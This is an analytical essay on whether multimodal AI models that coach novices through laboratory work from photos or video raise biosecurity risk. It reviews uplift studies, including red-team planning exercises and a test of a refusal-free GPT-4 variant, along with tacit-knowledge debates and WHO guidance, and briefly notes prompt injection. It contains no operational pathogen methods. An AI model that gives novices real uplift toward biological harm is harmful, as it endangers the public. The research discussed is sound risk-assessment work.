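# Multimodal AI models and biosecurity: does visual coaching in the laboratory add to the risk of misuse?

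## Background: multimodal models, laboratory skill and the meaning of uplift

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts more than one kind of input, such as text, images, audio and video. The World Health Organization calls such a system a large multi-modal model, or LMM. A text-only model depends on the user's description of a situation. With a multimodal model, the user can instead send a photograph or, in some products, stream live video.

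The difference matters most when the user does not know what to describe. A student in a teaching laboratory might dilute food colouring through a row of tubes and end up with a fourth tube darker than the third. To get help from a text-only model, the student must notice the odd tube and describe the problem. With a multimodal model, the student can photograph the row and ask what went wrong. Visual coaching is guidance that a model gives during a physical task, based on photographs or video of the person's own work.

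### The biosecurity worry

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same research can serve peaceful or harmful purposes. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) traced how each advance that makes biology easier also raises fears that untrained people will misuse it. AI models have revived those fears. An untrained person who intends harm faces barriers of knowledge (what to do, and in what order) and skill (doing it so that it works). Skill here means the ability to do the physical work of a biology laboratory, often called bench or wet-lab work. A chatbot that answers typed questions helps mainly with knowledge. Multimodal models differ because they might also help with skill, by analysing video of a person's hands as they work.

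Biological attacks have so far been rare. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), cites a terrorism database that lists 36 attacks with a biological weapon among 209,706 attacks over fifty years, or about 0.017 percent (the study prints 0.0001 percent, apparently a slip). The median death toll was zero. We cannot tell from the count alone whether such attacks are rare because the barriers are high or because few people want to try.

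### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much more people achieve with a model than comparable people achieve without it. The control group, which works without the model, usually has access to the internet. Most of the research concerns novices, people with little or no hands-on laboratory experience, though the exact definition varies between studies.

An invented example shows why a model's own test score doesn't measure uplift. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 written questions about dilution correctly. Forty beginners then try to make a dilution series of food colouring, 20 with the internet alone (the control group) and 20 with the internet and the model. Twelve people (60 percent) succeed in the control group, compared with 13 (65 percent) in the model group. The risk ratio, which is the model group's success rate divided by the control group's, is 65/60, or about 1.08. This ratio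 can't be worked out from the score of 95. Perhaps the internet already explained dilution well enough, and the remaining beginners failed because they drew air into the pipette.

If the instructors instead graded the same beginners, using the same model, on a written worksheet on the same subject, and 8 of 20 passed without the model and 18 of 20 with it, the risk ratio would change to 2.25. Uplift therefore depends on the task, the people and the resources they already had, so a figure for one task does not apply to another.

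The gap of one person between groups of 20 in the invented trial could also easily arise by chance. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time (a p-value below 0.05). A small study can fail to reach that threshold even when the model does help, so finding no significant difference does not show that the model made no difference.

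There is also evidence that people working with a model can do worse than the model alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, a large uplift. Yet the models often did better with no human involved, and the researchers concluded that the novices were not getting the best help the models could give. If people fail to use a model's full ability on written problems, they may use even less of it in physical laboratory work.

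### Tacit knowledge

A written laboratory protocol leaves out details that its author thinks too obvious to mention or cannot put into words. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge to the study of science, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge in observable terms, as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. For about 20 years, a team of physicists in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extremely long time once set vibrating, and no laboratory in the West could match the measurement. In 1998 a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow and then hosted a Russian colleague in their own laboratory for another week, but they still failed,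 even after trying 20 ways of hanging the crystal. They succeeded in June 1999, after a further week working with the same colleague, and one of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins reasonably attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, since one crystal that the Glasgow group had struggled with turned out to be poorer than the Russians had thought.

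Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, and writers on biosecurity have adapted his scheme.

**Relational tacit knowledge**, which biosecurity writers often call weak tacit knowledge, is knowledge that people could write down but seldom do. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". The expert may be keeping a secret or may not realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner does not know what to ask. For example, a technician may know that one incubator runs hot in warm weather but never think to mention it.

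**Somatic tacit knowledge** is knowledge held in the body, such as how to ride a bicycle. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the laboratory example of pipetting, the transfer of small measured volumes of liquid with a handheld device. A protocol may call for gentle pipetting, but how gentle depends on the liquid, the volume and the instrument, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. Experienced workers also learn to judge by eye whether a solution is too cloudy. In a comment on the essay, a reader who had handled DNA objected that basic hand-eye coordination is enough for most solutions. Both may be right about different tasks, which is a reason to distrust any single estimate of the skill barrier.

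**Collective tacit knowledge** is knowledge held by a group. For Collins, that group is a whole society. A baker's sense of when a loaf is good enough, for example, comes from living among people who eat bread. In biosecurity, the term more narrowly means the know-how that members of a working team build up together. Jefferson and colleagues give an example from iGEM, a competition in which student teams engineer biological systems. Members of one team specialised in different areas because they had no time to teach one another, and a student who had hoped to combine computer modelling with laboratory work gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks.

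Real tasks mix the three kinds of tacit knowledge, and they feel alike to the learner. The distinction still matters for coaching, because a camera pointed at a bench could reveal a relational gap or a clumsy movement more readily than the missing habits of a team. The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge also isn't fixed. Before anyone proposed a chatbot as a laboratory tutor, Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had already eroded some tacit knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether AI can pass on what remains. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that instructions confer no laboratory skill. The RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey, as summarised in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), hold that models can put into words much of the knowledge that is supposed to be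 a barrier.

### From planning studies to the bench

The first controlled studies tested knowledge on paper. Mouton and colleagues ran a red-team exercise, in which researchers play an adversary. Each of twelve three-person teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023.

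Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9, half of them for biological feasibility (B) and half for operational feasibility (O). The researchers combined the two into a viability score, the geometric mean:

V = √(B × O)

Viability is the geometric mean of a plan's two scores, so a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on the other. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets a viability of 3, where an ordinary average would give it 5. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. The teams with a model therefore scored 0.22 points lower, but this difference was well within the range of chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached the satisfactory range.

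Twelve teams is a small number, and the researchers thought that differences between teams mattered more than access to a model. Two extra teams with little background in biology or in language models had a model to use, and their plans scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15. One of the two models refused many questions, so its users went back to ordinary search. The exercise therefore tested the models together with their refusals, and it stopped before any laboratory work.

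OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, tested individuals instead of teams. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. On a 10-point scale for the accuracy of written answers, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

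Comparing those two figures mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of removing a safeguard, because only the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions without refusing. The figures therefore don't establish that experts benefit more than students.

OpenAI also tried to measure tacit knowledge by having graders score answers for completeness, meaning whether they contained the unwritten details that each step requires. The gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, again not significant, and OpenAI cautioned that people with a model may simply write more down. Such a score can cover only relational knowledge, which can be put into a written answer, and not skill that depends on trained hands. OpenAI said it had not tested whether anyone could carry out the physical work.

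Neither study, then, addressed the skill barrier, and both used models that later systems have far surpassed. Developers' judgements have since shifted. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biology in its safety framework, and that it was particularly concerned about users with little scientific training. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said that the company would not wait for a biological incident before settling on safeguards. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, multiple companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. These companies were acting on uncertainty about the risk and had not measured it.

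*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is the largest attempt to measure uplift in the laboratory. In this randomized trial, 153 novices did bench work over eight weeks, some with the internet alone and others with both the internet and AI models.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on visual coaching now comes in several forms, which differ in how close they get to a novice at a bench.

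| Kind of evidence | What people do to produce it | Main weakness on the question of coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Scholars infer what a model could add from history and from theories of skill | The conclusion depends heavily on assumptions about tacit knowledge |
| Official guidance | Public bodies set out benefits, risks and duties | It seldom includes new measurements |
| Benchmarks | Researchers score a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks | No human user takes part |
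| Demonstrations | Developers show a system guiding someone through a task | There is often no control group |
| Small pilots | A few people work with a model and a few without | Chance can swamp any effect |
| Randomized trial | Researchers assign many people by lot and compare success at the bench | It is slow and costly, and covers only the chosen tasks and models |
| Assessments by developers and institutes | Specialists test models, often before release | Outsiders may see only part of the method and results |

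More realistic tests take longer to run. A benchmark takes little time to run on a new model, but a trial with people can be out of date before it ends. Halfway through the study by Zhang and colleagues, which involved no laboratory work, Anthropic released a new model, and only 11 percent of the participants ever used it. A laboratory trial also needs space, materials and weeks of each participant's time. The most realistic evidence therefore tends to describe models that people have already replaced, so any judgement about current models has to rely partly on less realistic tests.

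## How a model could coach from images and video, and why that might matter

An instructor watching a student pipette coloured water looks at the tube, knows roughly how full it should be, speaks up if the level is wrong, and checks whether the student has fixed it. A model that coaches through a camera has to do each of these things as a separate step, and a mistake in any step can lead to bad advice.

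### The coaching loop

The process has six steps.

1. Images become tokens. A language model works on tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. To process a photograph, software divides it into small patches, and an encoder (a neural network that specialises in images) converts them into lists of numbers. The model processes these image tokens together with the words of the student's question.
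2. Software samples the video. A video is a series of still frames, often about 30 per second. Processing them all would take too many tokens, so the software keeps only some of them, perhaps one per second.
3. The model infers the state of the work. From the frames and the conversation so far, it might estimate that the student has filled four of eight tubes and is about to fill the fifth. This is an informed guess from patterns in pictures, and it can be wrong in ways that a measurement would not be.
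4. The model compares that state with the intended one. The intended state may come from a protocol that the student has uploaded, from a photograph of a good result, or from the model's general knowledge. Without a protocol, the model must also guess what the student is trying to do.
5. The model gives an instruction, in text or speech, such as to check the tip of the pipette for air.
6. The model checks the result in new frames, and the loop begins again. A system without this step can give advice, but it has no way to tell whether the student followed the advice or whether it worked.

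Errors carry forward through the loop. If the model mistakes the sixth tube for the fifth, its instruction will be wrong even if its comparison is correct.

How well the loop works depends partly on resolution, frame rate, delay and camera angle. The figures in the next four paragraphs are illustrative and don't describe any particular product.

Resolution limits the detail that reaches the model. Suppose a frame is 1,000 pixels wide and shows 50 centimetres of bench, so each pixel covers half a millimetre. A liquid level one millimetre too low then differs from the correct level by two pixels. If software shrinks the picture to half its width to save tokens, the difference falls to one pixel. The model can probably still recognise the rack and the pipette and follow the work in general, but it has little basis for comparing the levels or checking a correction. Moving the camera closer restores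 the detail, but the model may then be unable to tell which tube is in view.

Frame rate determines which events the model can detect. If a student releases the plunger too fast, the slip might last 0.3 seconds. At one frame per second, there is only a 30 percent chance that any frame captures it. At ten frames per second, about three frames would show it, but at 250 tokens per frame, the model would have to process 1.5 million tokens for ten minutes of work instead of 150,000. Some slips are easier to catch because they leave a trace. An air bubble can stay in the tip for several seconds, for example, so slow sampling may reveal the bubble even when it misses the movement that caused it.

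Delay is the time between an event and the model's response. A student who fills a tube every four seconds and hears a warning six seconds after a mistake is already working on another tube, and may correct the wrong one. Delay also interferes with the check. If the model has only processed frames from before the correction, it may repeat advice the student has already followed. Pausing after every tube would work for coloured water, but not for a task in which timing matters.

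The camera angle determines what the model can see. A camera above the rack shows which tube the student is filling but gives a poor view of the liquid level. A camera at the side shows the level clearly, but the front row of tubes may hide the back row, and the student's hand may cover the pipette tip at a key moment. A camera on the student's head follows the work more closely, but it shakes and turns away. The model can't recover details the camera didn't record, although it can prompt the student to turn the rack and hold a tube up to the light.

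### Four kinds of help

People use the word "coaching" for several kinds of help, and these make different demands on a model.

| Function | When | Example with coloured water | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Before the work | Shows how far to press the plunger before dipping the tip | Correct knowledge of the technique, but no view of the student |
| Recognition of objects and equipment | At any time | Identifies which of two pipettes holds the larger volume | One sharp picture |
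| Detection of errors | During the work | Warns that the tip contains air | Enough frames, a clear view of the tip and a short delay |
| Troubleshooting | After the work | Suggests why the fourth tube came out darker than the third | A picture of the result and an account of what the student did |

A model's success at one function is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. It may name every object on the bench correctly and still miss a half-filled pipette tip, because it can recognize objects by their overall shape but has to detect the error from a few pixels at one moment.

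The functions also differ in how much they could add to what a novice already has. The internet has plenty of demonstrations, and troubleshooting guides cover many common failures, but a web page can't observe the student's work. Error detection could therefore provide the most uplift over the internet alone, though a low frame rate or a long delay also impairs it more than the other functions. Troubleshooting falls in between, because a forum can help only with problems the student has noticed.

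### How small error rates add up over a long task

Coaching can also introduce errors, because a model that corrects mistakes will sometimes "correct" a step that was right. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. The numbers are not estimates of how well any model coaches or how hard any real task is.

Take a task with 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A student working alone gets each step right with probability p = 0.95, and the steps are independent, meaning that success at one has no bearing on success at another. The chance of finishing is p multiplied by itself 20 times:

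0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So a student who gets 95 percent of individual steps right finishes the whole task only 36 percent of the time.

Now add a coach that rescues a share r of the steps that would have failed and spoils a share s of the steps that would have succeeded. The new chance of success at each step is:

q = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r

| Coaching | Success at each step | Chance of finishing 20 steps |
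|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 36% |
| Rescues half of the errors | 0.975 | 60% |
| Rescues half, spoils 2% of correct steps | 0.956 | 41% |
| Rescues half, spoils 5% of correct steps | 0.928 | 22% |

With no spoiled steps, the risk ratio is about 1.7. Spoiling 2 percent of the correct steps reduces it to about 1.1, and at 5 percent the student would do better without the coach.

The break-even rate is the value of s at which coaching makes no difference. Setting q equal to p and solving for s gives:

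s = (1 − p)r / p = (0.05 × 0.5) / 0.95 ≈ 0.026

The coach therefore does net harm if it spoils more than about 2.6 percent of correct steps. This limit is low because correct steps outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so the coach has far more chances to spoil a step than to rescue one. The limit depends on the student's starting ability but not on the number of steps. It is 12.5 percent for a beginner who gets 80 percent of steps right and about 0.5 percent for a practised worker who gets 99 percent right, so the same coach could help the beginner and hinder the practised worker.

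Assuming that steps are independent could mislead in several ways. First, students differ in skill. If half of them succeed at 99 percent of steps and the other half at 91 percent, the average is still 95 percent, but about 48 percent of students finish, rather than 36 percent. Second, a student who holds the pipette badly will tend to err at every tube, so a single correction might prevent errors at many steps. Third, the coach can also repeat a mistake, for example if a poor camera angle makes every full tube look underfilled.

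A single difficult step can matter more than all the others. If one step in a 20-step procedure succeeds only 20 percent of the time and the camera can't show why it fails, perfect coaching on the other 19 steps can't raise the chance of finishing above 20 percent.

In the calculation, the student also gets only one attempt at each step. Suppose instead that the student notices every failure immediately and can repeat the step once, with the same 95 percent chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.75 percent of the time, and 95 percent of students finish without a coach. In real bench work, a failure may not show until the end, when the materials are gone and the worker can't tell which step failed. A coach could therefore be valuable just by revealing failures promptly, even if it had no better technique to teach.

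### The argument that coaching lowers the skill barrier

The worry about visual coaching rests on five premises:

1. Some novices have the information, materials and motive for a task but fail for lack of bench skill.
2. People learn much of that skill faster when someone watches and corrects them.
3. A model can judge the work from images well enough to supply the corrections.
4. Novices can use the corrections, and bad advice does not cancel out the good.
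5. Novices can't already get equivalent help from the internet.

If all five hold, more novices would succeed at bench work with coaching than without it. The size of the effect on biosecurity would still be uncertain, since a weapon requires much more than one successful laboratory task.

### Whether skill is what stops people

Some of the best evidence for a skill barrier comes from professionals in state weapons programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes. At one Soviet institute, leading virologists took about five years to develop the expertise for weapons work, even though specialists from another institute trained them. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. In *Rethinking the De-skilling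 Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes a Soviet production plant whose staff had extensive protocols and samples but could not make the product until its designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took three more years. These cases show that written instructions were not enough, even for professionals, but state programmes had much larger aims than a novice would, so the durations are a poor guide to how long a single bench task takes to learn.

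Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that tacit knowledge offers little protection. Their main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, he had no real scientific training, relied heavily on online sources and worked through repeated failures by himself. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

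The case shows that a determined person can sometimes do without a teacher. It doesn't show how often, because the researchers chose a man who succeeded, and nobody knows how many others gave up. The case also comes from chemistry. A study of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make both chemical and biological weapons, suggested that biology seems to require more hands-on knowledge. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) cite this study in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, but they don't treat the difference as absolute, and they note that Collins found tacit knowledge even in using a bread machine that comes with a manual. If trial and error can eventually replace a teacher, the skill barrier is largely a matter of time and persistence, and a coach might lower it by saving time.

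Another objection is that teams and materials matter more than any one person's manual skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that even a programme with the relevant information and expertise can fail, because success also depends on intangible factors. In the podcast interview, she says that these include organisation and management, and that secrecy adds to the difficulty because a covert programme has to keep its members from sharing what they know. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that no harm occurs until someone tests and releases a physical agent, and that researchers have yet to work out how much risk better information adds across the whole chain from information to harm.

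Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, reply that progress in laboratory automation and outsourcing may end shortages of reagents and equipment. This supports the general concern about AI models more than the concern about coaching, because a person who hands the work to a robot or a contractor has less need of a coach. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, likewise expects advanced laboratory robots to reduce the need for manual work. He also thinks that AI assistants could supply some of the knowledge that a team builds up across disciplines, because one model can draw on many fields.

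The objection about teams and materials is a reason to expect less harm from better bench skills, but it doesn't show that coaching fails to improve those skills. Coaching makes no difference to the danger if some other obstacle stops every novice, but it could still matter if a minority get past that obstacle.

### What a camera can pass on

Much of what an experienced lab worker knows doesn't show on camera. Olvera describes how researchers adjust their thumb pressure on a plunger, much as a guitarist adjusts a finger on a string, and how they may smell a contaminated culture before it looks wrong. Some judgements are visual but hard to explain. In the podcast interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mentions that biologists sometimes say cells look happy, and only experience teaches a newcomer what they mean.

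Watching an expert doesn't make someone able to do the work. Revill and Jefferson, quoted by Jefferson and colleagues, hold that somatic knowledge can't pass to another person "without the recipient learning by doing". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that such learning usually takes months of work side by side. She describes a postdoctoral researcher from Belgium who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one technique. He mastered it there but could not reproduce it at home, possibly because the water was different.

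A supporter of the coaching argument can accept that the learner has to practise. A coach gives feedback during that practice, so the learner repeats fewer mistakes. Human instructors can't feel a student's thumb on the plunger either. They infer the pressure from how fast the liquid moves, and a camera with a sufficient frame rate would record the same movement. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself accepts that some tacit knowledge becomes explicit when scientists work together and talk. The Belgian case shows that coaching has limits, however. An expert taught the researcher in person for a year, and he still failed when the conditions changed. A camera would not have shown the chemistry of the water, though a good troubleshooter might have asked about it.

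Sandbrink was relatively early in considering AI models as laboratory tutors. He expected them to give step-by-step instructions, help with troubleshooting and point out variables that a user did not know to ask about. He thought this could lower the barrier of weak tacit knowledge, such as unwritten adjustments to a protocol, but would do little to reduce the need for somatic skill. His discussion of multimodal models concerned their ability to demonstrate techniques by producing images and video. Watching a user and detecting errors is a different capability. Olvera lists real-time video feedback among the technologies that could eventually replace some tacit knowledge.

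Similar claims predate AI tutors. Marris and colleagues describe a background paper by the secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The paper proposed that web-based learning communities were helping to transfer tacit knowledge and that kits let less skilled people do work that once took significant training. Marris and colleagues objected that this might be true of weak tacit knowledge, but not of skills that people acquire by trial and error or from a master. A later paper at the Convention described the opposite trend, in which scientists found it so hard to reproduce one another's results that they had to work together in person. Revill and Jefferson accepted that tacit knowledge had eroded somewhat, but warned that neglecting what remains distorts perceptions of the threat.

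Visual coaching is closer to the relationship between master and apprentice than a kit or a web forum is, because the model responds to what the learner has just done. So the old objection applies to it less directly. But neither the history of weapons programmes nor the theory of tacit knowledge can settle whether a model can fill the master's role.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In an earlier version of their work, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) break technical work down into "elements of success" that a model can put into words, and report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a test case in virology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that some analysts reduce tacit knowledge to a set of tips that anyone could write down, and so leave out whatever is hard to write down. Dialogues with a model can't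 settle this, because both sides would expect a good model to give accurate guidance, and they disagree about what a novice could do with it.

Visual coaching would add little under the strongest form of either position. If words are enough, a text-only model already provides most of the help, and a camera adds only convenience. If the missing skill lies mostly in touch and in the habits of a team, a camera can't supply it. Coaching would matter most for errors that the novice doesn't notice but that a camera can show and a sentence can correct, such as an air bubble in a pipette tip. No one knows how many of the errors that stop novices are of this kind, and the answer probably differs from task to task.

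### Instructional videos and bad advice

Novices can already watch people do laboratory work online, and participants in the randomized trial of 153 novices preferred YouTube. If a video passes on most of what a learner can pick up by looking, a model that demonstrates the same technique adds little. But a video can't respond to what happens in the learner's own tube. Jefferson and colleagues report that student teams in the iGEM competition typically received considerable guidance from senior academics and still went through many cycles of failed experiments. Those students also had the internet, so online material evidently did not replace a supervisor. This supports the idea that personal guidance adds something, though the students were working on ambitious engineering projects and their guidance came from humans.

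The remaining objection is that the advice may be wrong. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites experiments in which AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors, and argues that a non-expert could not have identified them. George Mason University (2024) summarizes her further view that new tools, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they create. A camera might make this worse, because a model that comments on live video can seem to know the situation, and a novice may trust it more than a general instruction.

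Some errors are easy to spot. In a small test of live camera and voice guidance, the model referred to a red button that did not exist, which a user would soon discover by looking for it. Nothing similar would alert a beginner to a wrong volume stated with confidence. The final check in the loop could catch some bad advice, but if the camera angle made the model misjudge the liquid level the first time, the model will probably misjudge it again.

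A supporter can reply that advice only has to do more good than harm. The invented calculation illustrates how demanding that is. A beginner who makes many mistakes can tolerate more bad advice than a skilled worker, because fewer of the beginner's steps were right to begin with. But the skilled worker is better at recognising and ignoring a bad suggestion, so it would spoil a smaller share of correct steps. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI tools may help experts diagnose problems, if the experts test the suggestions in the laboratory. Brent and McKelvey, who otherwise disagree with her, complain that existing benchmarks don't measure how much models help people who already have skills. Someone with partial training might therefore gain more from visual coaching than a complete novice, although most of the concern has been about novices.

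Sandbrink suggests that an AI assistant could lead more people to attempt laboratory work by making it look more achievable. The chance that at least one succeeds would then go up, even if nobody's individual odds improve. An uplift study would miss this effect, because its participants have all agreed to attempt the task. To measure the effect on individual performance, Sandbrink asks for careful comparisons between AI systems and the internet. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe scientists using AI tools in real experiments, to see what they can do with the tools, where they run into difficulty and how they get past it.

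## What the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance says about multimodal models

Sandbrink and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley ask for evidence from people working with AI tools, whereas the World Health Organization (WHO) asked a group of experts to agree on how governments and companies should manage multimodal models in health care. The WHO set out the resulting guidance in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which the law firm Baker McKenzie, in *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance* (2024), dates to 18 January 2024. The guidance doesn't discuss biological weapons, pathogens, dual-use research or biosecurity, and it doesn't consider a model that coaches someone through a laboratory procedure. It is relevant to visual coaching only indirectly, mostly through its concerns about laypeople who rely on a model's answers.

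### Authors, purpose and method

Twenty experts from all of the WHO's regions met every two weeks for about four months. Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich and Partha Majumder of the Indian Statistical Institute chaired the group, and Rohit Malpani, a consultant, was the lead writer. The members came from universities, research institutes, foundations and digital-policy groups, and none listed an affiliation with a biosecurity organisation.

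The guidance was meant to help governments weigh the benefits and risks of these models for health and write policies for them. The group started from six principles the WHO published in 2021: protect autonomy, promote safety and the public interest, ensure transparency, foster accountability, ensure equity, and promote AI that is responsive and sustainable. The experts listed possible uses and risks, searched the literature, and settled their recommendations by consensus.

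The document therefore shows what a group of specialists thought governments and companies should do. The group ran no experiments and did not measure uplift. Many of the studies it cites tested a model's answers, not what people did with them. In one, independent evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to doctors' for nearly 80 percent of 195 questions from an online forum. Nobody in that comparison acted on the replies, so the result has the same limitation as the score of 95 in the invented dilution example.

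In its 2024 guidance, the WHO repeats its 2021 recommendation that regulators of medical products require results from randomized trials, not just comparisons of a system with existing datasets. The same standard would be reasonable for claims that a model makes novices better at bench work.

The WHO also uses the term "large multi-modal model" (LMM) loosely. It counts large language models as LMMs and treats the term as interchangeable with "general-purpose foundation model", so much of what it says about LMMs concerns text chatbots such as early versions of ChatGPT. The images it mentions are mainly medical images such as X-rays and mammograms. None of its examples involves pointing a camera at a person's hands.

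### Five uses in health care

According to MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, the guidance contains more than 40 recommendations and covers five broad uses. The examples and risks below are a selection of those the WHO gives.

| Use | Example | Some of the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and clinical care | A model drafts replies to patients' messages, and medical staff edit them | False answers, uncritical reliance, loss of clinical skill |
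| Use by patients | A chatbot answers questions about symptoms | False statements, manipulation, loss of privacy |
| Clerical work | A model drafts notes after an appointment | Errors, and different output after small changes to a prompt |
| Medical and nursing education | A chatbot plays a patient so that a student can practise an interview | False information, uncritical reliance, the burden of learning digital skills |
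| Research and drug development | A model summarises articles or analyses data | Invented references, lack of accountability, bias towards high-income countries |

Of the uses the WHO describes, education is the closest to laboratory coaching. Its examples are texts that adapt to a student's questions, practice in medical interviewing and diagnostic reasoning, and answers with the reasoning explained. These all involve reading or conversation, and none involves a model that watches a student carry out a procedure. The research uses, such as editing manuscripts and designing compounds, are also done on a computer. The WHO left its concerns about AI in drug development to a separate, forthcoming publication.

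### Risks the WHO lists

The WHO first warns that a model's false answers can be indistinguishable from true ones, because developers train these models to produce information that looks like facts. It cites a study in which language models invented material between 3 and 27 percent of the time when summarising a simple set of facts. Poor data adds to the problem. Health records contain errors, and most health data come from high-income settings, so a model may recommend a treatment that makes no sense in a poorer country.

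Automation bias, the tendency to overlook a computer's mistakes that a person should have spotted, makes these errors more dangerous. The WHO expects this bias in both professionals and patients. It also fears that doctors who hand routine duties to a model will eventually lose the competence to overrule it.

Other risks concern data and computer systems. Users may type in private medical information that the company keeps or that other users later see. Attackers may also use prompt injection, feeding a model text that makes it behave in ways its developer did not intend. The WHO is concerned here about data theft, fraud and disruption of hospital systems.

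For society as a whole, the WHO worries about the power of a few companies. It cites research showing that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. It also worries about the environment, and cites an estimate that training one early model used 700,000 litres of fresh water. Finally, it worries that people will come to treat models as authorities on knowledge.

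In the chapter on development, the WHO names eight risks that developers should address: bias, privacy, the treatment of data workers, carbon and water use, false or hateful content, safety and cybersecurity, the loss of human authority over knowledge, and exclusive control of the models. The WHO does not include biological misuse under "safety", though it could fit there. The word "weapons" appears only in the chapter on international governance, where the WHO notes that some world leaders and technology executives want a global framework for AI like the treaties on nuclear arms.

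The WHO doesn't mention biological misuse even as a subject that deserves separate work. It does this for another serious harm that the guidance leaves out, saying that models could worsen online gender-based violence, for example through faked images.

The group's subject was health care, and it seems never to have considered the question, so the omission is not a judgement that the risk is small. Others had already begun to study it. Sandbrink wrote about AI and biological misuse in 2023, and OpenAI published its experiment with GPT-4 only 13 days after the WHO's guidance came out.

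### Recommendations that bear on misuse

The WHO organises its recommendations by three stages in a model's life. In development, a company or other organisation trains the model. In provision, a company adapts it into a service or product. In deployment, a hospital, health ministry or other customer puts it to use. One company may do all three. The stages matter for assigning responsibility because a hospital can't correct a flaw in data that the developer chose.

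For the development stage, the WHO recommends red teaming and a "pre-mortem", in which developers imagine how the model might fail and work backwards to the causes. Either method could cover biological misuse if specialists in the subject took part, though the WHO's example of what red teams might find is a biased opinion. The WHO also wants governments to audit models early in development and to set requirements for their predictability and safety.

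The WHO says a developer that doesn't want its model used for medicine can refuse to license it to makers of medical applications, block medical questions, or clearly warn users and direct them to proper help. Developers could apply similar measures to requests about hazardous laboratory work, and some companies have since built safeguards for biology. The WHO also recommends that independent auditors check impact assessments before and after a product's release, and that governments consider requiring companies to disclose how a model performed in internal tests.

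Most of these rules would cover only products for health care. The WHO quotes a regulator who thought a general-purpose model was unlikely to count as a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A general chatbot that helps someone use a pipette, however well, would probably escape medical regulation for the same reason.

The WHO accepts that risks will remain when a model is deployed, even after careful design and regulation, partly because users may apply it in ways that neither the developer nor the provider anticipated. Laboratory coaching by a general-purpose model could be one such use. For models in large-scale use, the WHO recommends mandatory audits by independent third parties, with published results. It also expects the organisation deploying a model to suspend it or take it off the market in some circumstances.

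These measures mainly address harm to users and patients when a model fails, for example when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice. The WHO's liability proposals likewise aim to ensure that people can claim compensation when a model injures them. Biosecurity specialists worry instead about a model that works well for a user who harms someone else. Some of the WHO's remedies could therefore reduce the first problem but worsen the second. More accurate answers, lower prices and support for more languages would all help patients, but they would also help a novice with bad intentions. The WHO doesn't discuss such novices, so it doesn't address this tension.

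### Open-source models

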